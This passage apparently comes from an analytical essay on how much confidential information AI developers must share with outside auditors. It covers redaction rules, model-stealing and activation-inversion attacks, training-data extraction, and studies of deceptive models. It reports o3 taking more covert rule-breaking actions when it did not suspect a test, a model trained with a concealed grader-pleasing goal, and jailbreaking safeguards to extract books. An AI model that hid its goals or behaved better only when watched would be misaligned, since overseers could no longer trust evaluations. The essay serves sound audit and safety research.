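- floor: s(m) = s(n) implies f(m) = f(n).

Under the ceiling, two situations that differ only in secret details must look the same. Under the floor, two situations that differ in a required fact must look different. Putting the two together gives

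e(m) = e(n) implies f(m) = f(n).

In other words, the required information must follow from the permitted information. If it does not, nobody can comply with the whole agreement.

Suppose a contract lets an auditor publish a model's score only as a band of ten points, such as 50 to 59, and also requires the auditor to say whether the model reached the danger line. The two clauses are compatible if the line is at 50 but conflict if it is at 55, because the first requires scores of 52 and 57 to look the same and the second requires the auditor to distinguish them. The parties could discover this before signing. Transluce's terms might contain a similar conflict if OpenAI also promised that the public would learn of any serious failure in its tests, because the failure might show up only on an internal model.

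A floor needs more than this formula to work as a rule. It needs a deadline, or the developer can always promise to comply later. It must also require the information to be intelligible, since a developer could satisfy the formula by burying one crucial number in a million pages. A program that printed "pass" for every failure and "fail" for every pass would also satisfy it, because someone who knew the labels were swapped could reverse them. Real readers would not know this, so the floor must also require honest reporting.

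### Selective evidence

An honest audit report can still be incomplete. Suppose OpenAI has 20 alignment tests, 15 that work well and five that work badly, and it gives Transluce ten of the good ones. Each document is genuine, and Transluce accurately reports that all ten tests work well, but readers would still get a false picture of OpenAI's testing.

The branch of information-flow theory that deals with integrity (whether information is trustworthy) seems the natural place to look for a remedy. Sabelfeld and Sands describe integrity as the counterpart of confidentiality: instead of stopping secrets from affecting public outputs, a system stops untrusted inputs from affecting trusted ones. Let v(a, m) be the auditor's verdict if the facts are m and the developer behaves in way a. One could require that, for any two kinds of behaviour a and a′,

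v(a, m) = v(a′, m).

This test holds the facts fixed and varies the developer's behaviour, including which evidence it hands over, whereas noninterference varies the secrets under fixed behaviour.

The integrity test describes the goal well, but an auditor cannot meet it alone. If one company has only ten test results, all good, and another has 20 but hands over only the same ten, the auditor sees the same evidence and must reach the same verdict. If the five bad results the second company withheld would have changed that verdict, the company has influenced it. An auditor could avoid this influence by always writing "no opinion", which would pass the integrity test but violate any sensible floor on how informative a verdict must be.

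Marking the developer's evidence as untrusted and endorsing it after checks does not solve this either, because checks can show that a transcript is genuine but cannot rule out the existence of others. The developer has to accept limits on its own choices. For example, it could give Transluce a complete list of its tests and let Transluce pick ten at random, which would leave about a 1.6% chance of missing all five bad ones.

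Transluce's current terms offer little protection of this kind. OpenAI provides "select" evaluations, and Transluce can request others but cannot insist on them. Transluce also has to know or suspect that a test exists before it can request it, so a full list of tests might be more useful to it than several extra transcripts. A formal policy can require such a list and a random selection of tests from it. Someone would still have to check independently that the developer had left nothing off, for instance by comparing the list with records of computing use or by asking the employees who run the tests.

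### Defining "confidential" and "unfavourable"

The rule for the public report still depends on the undefined list `redactions`. OpenAI may request redactions of "intellectual property and other non-public information". Read literally, that phrase covers nearly all the evidence in the report, because almost everything Transluce learns inside OpenAI is non-public. It is much broader than trade secrets, which Reuters reported were one of the companies' main concerns in negotiations with evaluators.

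The parties could replace the phrase with a list of secrets, such as the composition of the training data or the threshold of a filter. The list would cover only items that OpenAI can name in advance. Transluce says that it cannot predict exactly what its final report will include, and an auditor may find something that nobody thought to list. Allowing the publication of everything unlisted would risk exposing an unforeseen secret, while forbidding it would stop Transluce from publishing an unforeseen danger.

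Apollo's rule against redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable depends on OpenAI's motive. A more testable rule would allow OpenAI to remove a detail only if it would have removed the same kind of detail from a favourable report. For example, if OpenAI would publish the number of cases a monitor missed when it was two but not when it was 200, the result is influencing the redaction. OpenAI could prevent this by deciding which kinds of numbers to withhold before anyone runs the test.

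That rule would prevent many bad redactions, but also some good ones. A method for defeating a model's safeguards is dangerous to publish only if it works, which is also when the finding is unfavourable to OpenAI. OpenAI would then have a good reason to redact the details, because they may help criminals, but that reason would depend on the result that embarrasses it. No definition can put such details in only one category, because they belong in both.

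A policy can deal with this by naming a judge instead of defining the terms. The code for the public report could replace the test `passage not in redactions` with

```
not judge_upholds_redaction(passage)
```

The theory allows this, since it has always included rules about who may release information. Many policies already name someone to decide what is released, although not always a neutral party. For the Frontier Risk Report, each company decided which of its own non-public information METR could disclose.

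Transluce's agreement is a step towards a more independent arrangement. The Safety and Security Committee receives the unredacted findings, so it can check OpenAI's proposed redactions against the original, and Transluce can approach the committee without going through management. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, not its stockholders' financial interests, when making decisions about safety and security. It is less clear whether a dispute over a redaction counts as such a decision.

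The summary calls the committee independent but does not state whether it can overrule a redaction, how quickly it must answer or what standard it should apply. A contract could include these ordinary terms. A formal policy could then check that the committee had seen the full report, ruled before the deadline and had its ruling carried out. Readers would still have to decide how far to trust the committee, because the policy could not check whether the ruling was right.

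## Does releasing one fact about a model give away others?

The example policy for Transluce names the kinds of models, transcripts and tests that OpenAI may release. Such a list limits what an auditor learns only if someone can work out what else the released items reveal. For averages of test scores, this can be done with subtraction. It is much harder for neural networks. OpenAI and Google, for example, once sold access to models through interfaces that revealed design details both companies meant to keep secret.

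### Output scores and the size of a model

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To choose the next token, a model scores every token in its vocabulary. It calculates these scores from a much shorter list of numbers, called activations, whose length is the model's hidden size. Versions of Meta's LLaMA have hidden sizes between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A larger hidden size often means a larger model. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and architecture from its technical report on the model.

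Let g(p) be the list of activations for a prompt p, and let W be the weights of the final layer. The scores are then

W · g(p).

This multiplication produces a longer list, but it cannot add information. For example, a tiny model might have two activations, a and b, and three tokens whose scores are a, b and a + b. It might give the scores (4, 1, 5) for one prompt and (2, 3, 5) for another. Anyone who collects enough of these scores can see that the third is always the sum of the first two. The three scores therefore carry only two numbers' worth of information, so the hidden size is 2. The pattern also reveals something about the weights in W.

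In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this principle to measure five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Together, these two features were enough to reconstruct the full list of scores.

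| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of extracting the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were right. The extracted layers were nearly identical to the real ones, apart from a change of coordinates that cannot be determined from the scores alone.

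Delimited release would allow all of this. The hidden size is a function of the scores, so a policy that permits releasing the scores for any prompt also permits releasing the hidden size, whatever the policy's author intended. The same holds for the final layer, up to the change of coordinates.

The possible defences also raise problems similar to those in the theory. Carlini and colleagues found that the attack was ten times cheaper with both features than with one, and suggested letting customers use either feature, but not both, in the same query. A plain list of escape hatches cannot express that rule. They also considered limiting the number of queries about each prompt, but a limit based on the hidden size would itself reveal the hidden size.

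OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. The harm was probably small, since the method recovers only one layer and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it. But auditors may receive more than customers. In the access levels Charnock and colleagues propose, AL2 includes token probabilities and AL3 adds activations. An auditor with the full scores and the final activations could solve for W directly, because the activations supply the missing coordinates.

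### Activations and the prompts behind them

Activations are long lists of decimals, and a developer might hope to share them without sharing the text that produced them. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, show that this is usually a mistake. Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the standard design for language models. Let r(s) be the activations at the last token of a prompt s in a trained model. With probability one, for all prompts s and s′ up to the model's maximum length,

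s ≠ s′ implies r(s) ≠ r(s′).

Different prompts therefore never produce the same activations. The activations are an invertible function of the prompt, so releasing them releases the prompt.

The proof considers the distance between two prompts' activations as the model's weights vary. This distance depends so smoothly on the weights that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, much as a curve drawn on paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of falling in the zero-volume set. Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that training does not move the weights into it.

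The theorem assumes smooth components, starting weights drawn from a continuous distribution, ordinary gradient descent and exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, adds that common training shortcuts, such as capping large updates, fall outside this kind of proof. The experiments are therefore important because they test real models. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts in several models and found no two with the same activations. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts that were hardest to tell apart, and again found no match among more than 343 billion pairs.

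They also built a method that recovers the text one token at a time, which is possible because the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small, an old and small model, without error, taking 28 seconds on average. It also made no errors on ten-token prompts from compressed versions of two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

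Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different method to recover 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2. Most of the errors involved common function words, and the method recovered content words almost perfectly. It also detects its own mistakes, so someone using it would know which passages to trust.

Both methods need activations from every position in the prompt and access to the model that produced them. Someone who stole a file of activations from a closed model would not have that access. An auditor with AL3 access might have both, since an interface that runs the model on any text and returns the activations would at least allow a slow search.

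This matters when the activations come from text the auditor may not read, such as users' conversations, employees' research questions or the developer's confidential instructions to the model. It does not matter when the auditor wrote the prompts. Suppose that Ana has not agreed to let an auditor read her chat with a model. Under the decentralised label model, the activations from that chat need the same label as the chat. Nikolaou and colleagues similarly argue, about data protection, that anyone who stores or transmits activations is in effect handling the user's exact words.

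### Rounding, noise and partial activations

A developer could make the activations less precise before releasing them, but mild rounding does not seem to help. Von Strauss found no matching activations after rounding each number to 8 bits, and only a modest number at 4 bits.

Adding random noise to a model's activations can hide the prompt, but it may also make the activations useless. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested 1,536 combinations of noise, model and layer. In each test, an attacker received noisy activations from one token and tried to pick the right prompt from a large set of candidates. No combination both limited the attacker to succeeding at most half the time and let the model, working from the noisy activations, choose its usual next token at least half the time.

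Testing against a weak attacker can mislead a developer about how much a release gives away. Bell designed the noise to disrupt an attacker's comparisons as much as possible for a given loss of usefulness. On Mistral 7B, this cut the attacker's success to 7%, compared with 93–95% for simpler noise at the same loss. But once the attacker knew the shape of the noise and could account for it, success rose to 100%.

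Bell's result covers only one family of random noise and models of up to about 15 billion parameters. A model that Bell designed and trained for the purpose did reach the middle ground, although it was worse at predicting text. What is useful to an auditor may also differ from what is useful for predicting the next token. For example, an auditor looking for signs of deception might tolerate noise that ruins the model's writing.

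Releasing fewer activations offers more protection in practice. Bell trained a program to reconstruct 32-token passages from GPT-2's activations. It recovered 94% of the passages exactly when given the activations at every token, and none when given only those at the last token. The theorem still guarantees that the last token's activations identify the prompt, so the protection depends on how hard it is to compute the prompt from them, as with a hashed password. This protection is weaker against someone who already has a list of likely prompts.

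Output probabilities may have the same problem. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how the theorem extends to a model's full list of next-token probabilities, under the same assumptions. However, *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that language models are not strictly invertible, and count as invertible only if the inputs are limited to actual language. This limit offers little protection, because the prompts a developer wants to keep private are nearly always ordinary text.

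### Training data

Even a model's ordinary answers can contain secrets, because models memorise some of the text they learn from. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover published books from four commercial models. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They first had to get around the safeguards of the Claude and GPT models. Most of their experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less.

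Famous books are unusual because they appear many times in the training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), models given the start of a training passage continued it exactly in about 1–2% of attempts. For passages that occurred at least ten times in the data, the rate was nearly 50% in two tests with 26 passages each, but 2.8% in a larger test of another model, OLMo 3. Some other studies exaggerate how much models memorise. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) notes that a capable model will also repeat text that was not in its training data if the prompt contains it, and researchers can mistake this for memorisation.

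Whoever writes a declassification policy cannot list in advance what a model's answers will reveal about its training data. The developer may not know which passages the model has memorised, and an auditor could publish a transcript without noticing that part of it came from someone's private document.

A model's weights can reveal the general make-up of its training data as well as particular passages. The evidence so far mostly concerns fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared small models before and after fine-tuning to estimate how much of the new data came from each of several known categories. The estimates for BERT, an early language model, were off by an average of about 5 percentage points per category, compared with 15 for a guess of equal shares. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin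 and colleagues, 2025) used a similar comparison to choose public documents that could stand in for the hidden data. A news classifier trained on the chosen documents was right 80% of the time, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the expert benchmark.

Activations alone can reveal the subject of fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activations before and after training on a single theme, such as risky financial advice. The differences pointed to the theme even when the models were processing unrelated web pages. An AI agent given these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the effect, so it may be much weaker in commercial models, which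 are trained on very varied data. Still, giving an auditor activations from two successive checkpoints could reveal the purpose of the training between them, even if the policy withheld every training document.

### Distillation

A company that trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model may gain much of that model's ability without learning any particular secret about it. A list of escape hatches is poorly suited to preventing this, because each answer is harmless on its own and the company benefits from collecting a great many.

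Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, show that hiding raw reasoning traces gives only limited protection. They trained a model to write plausible reasoning from the answers and short summaries that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini reveals, then trained smaller models on this invented reasoning. One of these, a Llama model, scored 52.4% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 16.4% when it learned from the answers and summaries alone. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) points out that Zhang and colleagues learned what reasoning looks like from a single other model. Their method may therefore work less well on models that reason in unfamiliar ways.

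When Zhang and colleagues tested a version of their method on DeepSeek-R1, whose traces are public, the overlap in wording between the invented traces and the real ones was only about 53 on a scale of 0 to 100. Such traces may be good enough to teach another model mathematics, but they are useless to an auditor who wants to know whether a model recognised a test, because they are not evidence of what the model wrote. Hiding the real traces can therefore hinder an auditor more than it hinders a determined rival.

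Limiting the number of outputs released is a better defence against distillation. In February 2026, three American developers reported large-scale extraction of their models' outputs, according to the online journal Just Security. The smallest of the three campaigns Anthropic described involved more than 150,000 exchanges, while the investigators of the Hugging Face incident received about 1,300 transcripts. An audit that runs automated tests may need far more exchanges than that, but a developer can usually set a limit that allows the tests and is still far below the size of a distillation campaign.

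### Does it matter if auditors are trustworthy?

A developer could object that all this describes what an attacker might do, whereas auditors are few, vetted and bound by contract. The formal definitions do not distinguish honest auditors from attackers.

Carlini and colleagues' study is good evidence for this objection. They asked permission before extracting anything and deleted the data afterwards. They worked out the hidden sizes of the GPT-3.5 models from the scores but withheld those sizes at OpenAI's request, and they chose not to extract the models' final layers.

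The objection has less force for the second release, because nobody vets the readers of a public report. Publishing activations from a confidential conversation would be reckless even if every auditor were honest. The objection also assumes that outsiders cannot reach what the auditor holds. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) warns that remote evaluations are vulnerable to model theft and other cyberattacks, and recommends technical and physical safeguards alongside contracts. Anthropic lists security research programmes among the routes that distillers most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts, so a developer has to check that the people asking for access are really auditors.

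The number of auditors may also grow. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a range of possible arrangements, from a small group of embedded evaluators with deep access to a large body of more independent auditors with limited access. Personal trust works better with a small group, so a developer with hundreds of auditors would depend more on limiting what each could infer.

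A contract clause that protects only listed documents might not cover a hidden size that an auditor calculated from permitted scores. A ban on all attempts to reconstruct secrets would cover it, but could also block useful tests, such as trying to extract personal data to check whether a model leaks it. A contract between a developer and an auditor also does not replace Ana's consent to the release of her conversation.

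### What a developer can release in part

The "what" part of a policy works better for some artefacts than for others:

| Artefact | What else it may reveal | Is a partial release meaningful? |
|---|---|---|
| A test score or verdict | Other scores, by arithmetic | Yes, if someone keeps track of earlier releases |
| Answers to an auditor's prompts | Memorised text; the model's abilities | Partly: a limit on quantity hinders distillation but may not stop memorised passages |
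| Output scores | The hidden size and final layer; possibly hidden prompts | Yes, if the auditor sees only a few scores and cannot adjust them |
| Reasoning traces | The model's abilities; confidential instructions or user data | Yes, for a limited number that someone has checked for such material |
| Activations at every token | The whole prompt | No, if the prompt is secret |
| Activations from two checkpoints | The subject of the training between them | Uncertain: the evidence comes mainly from narrow fine-tuning |
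| Weights | The model's abilities, memorised text and some facts about its training data | No |

Partial release works best when the developer's system calculates a small result and releases only that. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a model is lying could run a detector on its activations and receive one score for each answer instead of the activations. The policy would also have to limit the number of detectors, because if each score is a weighted sum of the activations and the auditor can choose the weights, they could work out every activation by using as many different detectors as there are activations.

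A single score also measures only what the detector's designer chose to test for. An auditor who suspects a different problem, or doubts that the detector works, would need to see more than the score.

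## How much must a developer reveal for an audit to work?

Under the principle of least privilege in computer security, a program receives only the permissions its task requires. An equivalent rule for audits, which might be called least release, is that a developer should reveal only what the auditor's question requires. This rule would limit how much an auditor could infer, but someone must first find out what each kind of question requires.

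In 2024, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued for giving auditors deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured how well simulated auditors performed with different amounts of access and other resources.

### How the simulated audits worked

In each simulation, the auditor was a probe, a small neural network that Goyal and colleagues trained to answer one question about a model. They varied how much of the model was available to the probe (access), how many queries or transcripts it could use (data) and how many adjustable numbers, or parameters, it had (compute).

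At the lowest access level, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the numerical score or word probabilities behind that answer. Higher levels added activations from the model's hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the layer nearest the output and moving back towards the input.

Let P(ℓ, n, p) be the best audit quality found with access level ℓ, n queries and a probe of p parameters. Two bundles of resources are interchangeable if

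P(ℓ, n, p) = P(ℓ′, n′, p′).

Suppose an auditor with 1,000 queries and no activations does as well as one with 100 queries and every activation. A developer that wants to protect its activations could then offer 900 extra queries instead. Goyal and colleagues looked for such trades by testing a grid of combinations, running each 64 times.

### Fairness gaps

In the first task, the probe estimated a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. For example, if a lending model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 15 percentage points. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, rewarding or penalising the gap during training so that it varied widely across the models.

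More access reduced the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Larger probes reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 4 to 10 points when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. With 100 queries and a large probe, the yes-or-no predictions alone gave quite accurate estimates.

This makes sense because the auditor needs the fairness gap, which is calculated from the model's answers. A declassification policy can therefore withhold the activations with little effect on the audit.

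### Substituted answers

In the second task, the developer cheats by sending back the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor asked about. In a lending audit, for instance, the auditor might ask about an applicant the model would reject and receive the response for a similar applicant it would accept. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task and chose substitute inputs that reversed the prediction but left the model's confidence about the same.

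The probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen manipulated response than to a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

With predictions alone, the probes had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance, regardless of their size or the number of queries. A "yes" could come from any applicant, so it doesn't reveal a switch. Adding the numerical score behind the prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added 0.05, perhaps because it is closest to the input and keeps more information about it. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

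Access therefore matters much more when the auditor distrusts the developer's answers. But even with the gains above, the average AUROC was only about 0.69, including the audits with very few queries, so activations were far from a reliable safeguard. The simulated developer also passed on the substitute's activations unaltered. Goyal and colleagues expect convincingly forging activations at several layers to be harder than changing one answer, but they did not test a developer who tried.

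### Lies by language models

The third task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Each model judged whether statements were true or false, with instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

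The hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. Transcripts and access could partly replace each other, as these average scores show:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Using thirty times as many transcripts almost made up for the missing layer. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

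Results varied widely between the models behind these averages. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. Mistral was the only model for which scores kept improving with access to deeper layers. An access level written into a contract after tests on one model could therefore be badly wrong for the next.

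The probes also needed much less than full access to activations. Goyal and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over the whole reply and compressed them to 256 numbers. A developer could do this processing itself and give the auditor only the compressed numbers, although the experiment did not measure how well the compression hides the original text.

The probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knew something because the user had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC was 0.99 for the kind of lie in the training examples but 0.67 for new kinds. In one new kind, models under similar pressure deliberately chose a different answer. For these lies, the scores for Llama and Mistral fell to about 0.5, and more access made the probes worse. More data often lowered the scores too.

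Goyal and colleagues suggest that the activations may partly reflect the instruction to lie. If so, the probes learned to detect that instruction as well as the lie, and would be less useful when a model lies without being told to. The activations would also have leaked information about the hidden instructions.

### How far the numbers can guide a contract

The first two tasks used very simple models, which took five numbers as input and had at most 32 units in a layer. In all three tasks, the researchers already knew the right answers and could use them to train the probes. A real auditor often doesn't have those answers, because nobody has recorded which of an unreleased model's statements are lies.

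The method could also understate or overstate what auditors can achieve. Other auditing methods might achieve more with the same resources, so the results are lower bounds on what is possible. But the trade-off charts use the best of 64 runs on the test data, which may make a typical probe look better than it is. The experiments also leave out weights, training data and internal documents, which are among the items developers most want to protect. The results are more useful for deciding which resource to negotiate over than for setting an exact number of queries.

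### Searching for a hidden objective

An earlier experiment gave human auditors a less specific task. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model with the concealed goal of producing whatever the automated graders used in training would rate highly, including answers that the graders overrated by mistake. Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing what to look for. The three teams with the model's weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only query the model through an API, did not.

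This is good evidence that access to a model's weights and training data can reveal a problem that conversation with the model does not, but weaker evidence about how much access is necessary. Only one team worked without the weights and data, and its failure might partly reflect its members or methods. The successful teams had both, so the comparison cannot separate the value of the weights from that of the training data.

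### Models that recognise a test

Some models behave better when they detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a collaboration with Brundage's organisation AVERI, argues that auditors should assume this affects every black-box test.

In work with OpenAI, researchers edited the reasoning of the model o3 to remove passages in which it considered whether it was being tested. The rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in other runs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The researchers had to change reasoning traces and let the model continue from them, so permission to read the traces would not have been enough. A declassification policy therefore has to list what auditors may do to a model as well as what they may read.

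Traces can also fail to show that a model is aware of being tested. Anthropic found unspoken signs of this awareness in the activations of its Mythos Preview model at a rate of 6.5%, while the model put such awareness into words at a rate of 0.8%. A separate method, which translates activations into text, found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time. These figures depend on how well the detectors work, and the lie-detection results are a reason for caution when detectors are used on unfamiliar cases.

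Apollo Research asks for raw traces, the ability to train the model further, versions with fewer safeguards, relevant tools, and activations. If a developer can make its model less aware that it is being tested by altering its activations, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. Giving them that ability would require at least the deepest level of access that Charnock and colleagues propose.

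Apollo has a stake in this argument because it carries out such evaluations. But its proposal includes a form of least release. A developer could withhold a method its own staff used by showing that the method was unnecessary or that an alternative would work equally well. The developer would have to prove this, whereas under a list of permitted items the auditor usually has to ask for anything not on the list.

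### Evidence from before the final model

Some safety claims are about a model's history, which an auditor cannot fully learn even with full access to the final version. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* describes an alignment assessment as an analysis of a developer's internal incidents and of whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. To assess the effect of training, an auditor has to know what it rewarded and how the model behaved during it.

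Apollo Research sets out four claims about subversion that a developer should be able to support. The evidence in the second column is a suggestion about what an auditor would need to check them:

| Claim | Evidence that an auditor would probably need |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training tasks, the rules for rewarding answers, and checkpoints |
| Strong tests found no tendency towards it | The tested models, full transcripts and the means to run new tests |
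| Models never attempted it during internal use | Logs that cover all internal use, and incident reports |
| Developers would detect subversive reasoning | Raw traces, the monitoring systems and the behaviour they missed |

The essay *we need 3rd party training run assessments* considers a similar claim, that no checkpoint was gaming its training in pursuit of a seriously misaligned goal. It argues that the supporting evidence is too sensitive to publish, so outsiders have no reason to trust the developer's own assessment.

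METR has reviewed sections of Anthropic's risk reports with both limited and extensive access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so one cannot attribute this partial disagreement to the extra access. Still, the additional data gave METR evidence beyond Anthropic's own account.

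### How access limits confidence

Even for a single question, the access an auditor needs depends on how sure the public wants to be of the answer and how much it trusts the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify, whereas the three access levels of Charnock and colleagues describe only what an auditor receives.

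| Level | Typical access and duration | What auditors can detect | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Queries to several versions of a model, reasoning traces and some internal information, for weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Deliberate concealment; abilities that are hard to bring out |
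| AAL-2 (moderate) | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, decision records and staff interviews, for at least several months | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | White-box access to all models, training data and authority to examine anything, for several years | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
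| AAL-4 (very high) | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and several independent teams, continuously | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The levels also limit what an auditor can conclude. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new cyberattacks. At AAL-3, the auditor could check records of computing use and report that the company had carried out no large undisclosed training runs, a claim for which an AAL-1 auditor would have to take the company's word.

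In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered the two higher levels not yet technically and organisationally feasible. Their very rough cost estimates were $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, about $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

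These levels rest on expert judgement and examples from other industries, not on measured rates of detection. The fairness experiment suggests that more queries can sometimes help an auditor more than deeper access. But that experiment concerned a property of one model, and querying a model, however many times, would not reveal that its developer was secretly training another.

A least-release policy therefore has to state both the question the audit must answer and how confident the answer must be. It also needs a rule for when a developer refuses access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company withholds access without adequate justification. Under this rule, a developer could still withhold its records, but it could not expect the same verdict as a company that had opened them.

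### Where least release works and where it fails

Least release suits a question the parties can define before the audit begins. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) separates fixed tests for known risks from monitoring and from adversarial auditing, which stress-tests a model's alignment. For a fixed test, the parties can agree on a measure and find out how much material an auditor needs to calculate it. Giving the auditor more may create risks without improving the answer. The American think tank Brookings makes a related point in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), and the lie detectors that became worse with more access are an example.

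Many of the most important questions are less settled. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not yet make standard, structured claims about safety that auditors could cleanly verify or refute. Researchers also lack agreed methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Without knowing which measurement would answer a question, nobody can work out the smallest release that would support that measurement.

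The mathematics of partial knowledge shows how quickly the requirement grows. If an auditor wants to know a fact f₁, the smallest sufficient release distinguishes only between the classes of its relation, ⟨f₁⟩. If the auditor might also need f₂, …, fₖ, the release must distinguish between the classes of

⟨f₁⟩ ∩ ⟨f₂⟩ ∩ … ∩ ⟨fₖ⟩.

Just ten independent yes-or-no facts produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 classes. An auditor who cannot rule out any kind of problem in advance would need to see almost everything. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident ran into a version of this problem in practice when OpenAI's first search for transcripts was too narrow.

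One solution is to show auditors a lot and limit what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends deep access on roughly these grounds. Publishing some safety information could help malicious actors or competitors, so Anthropic shows it to evaluators, who then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The company aims to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Least release would then apply mainly to the published report. The drawback is that more people learn the developer's secrets.

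Another solution is to release information in stages. Suppose a developer has 1,000 incident reports. An auditor could read a one-line description of each, open 20 that look unusual and another 20 drawn at random from the whole list, and then request more based on what they contain. The auditor can use the random reports to check the developer's descriptions. If 50 of the 1,000 descriptions conceal something serious, a random draw of 20 will include at least one of them about 65% of the time. The auditor would see only a small part of the archive at first but could still discover a problem that nobody named in the agreement. This works only if the developer has to grant reasonable follow-up requests. If it may refuse them all, the auditor can investigate only the problems that appear in the first 40 reports.

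## Can software or secure facilities enforce the policy?

An audit contract deters leaks mainly by threatening a penalty. Computer scientists have built tools that prevent programs from releasing information against a policy. An audit also involves people, offices and documents, which these tools do not cover.

### Compilers that reject leaks

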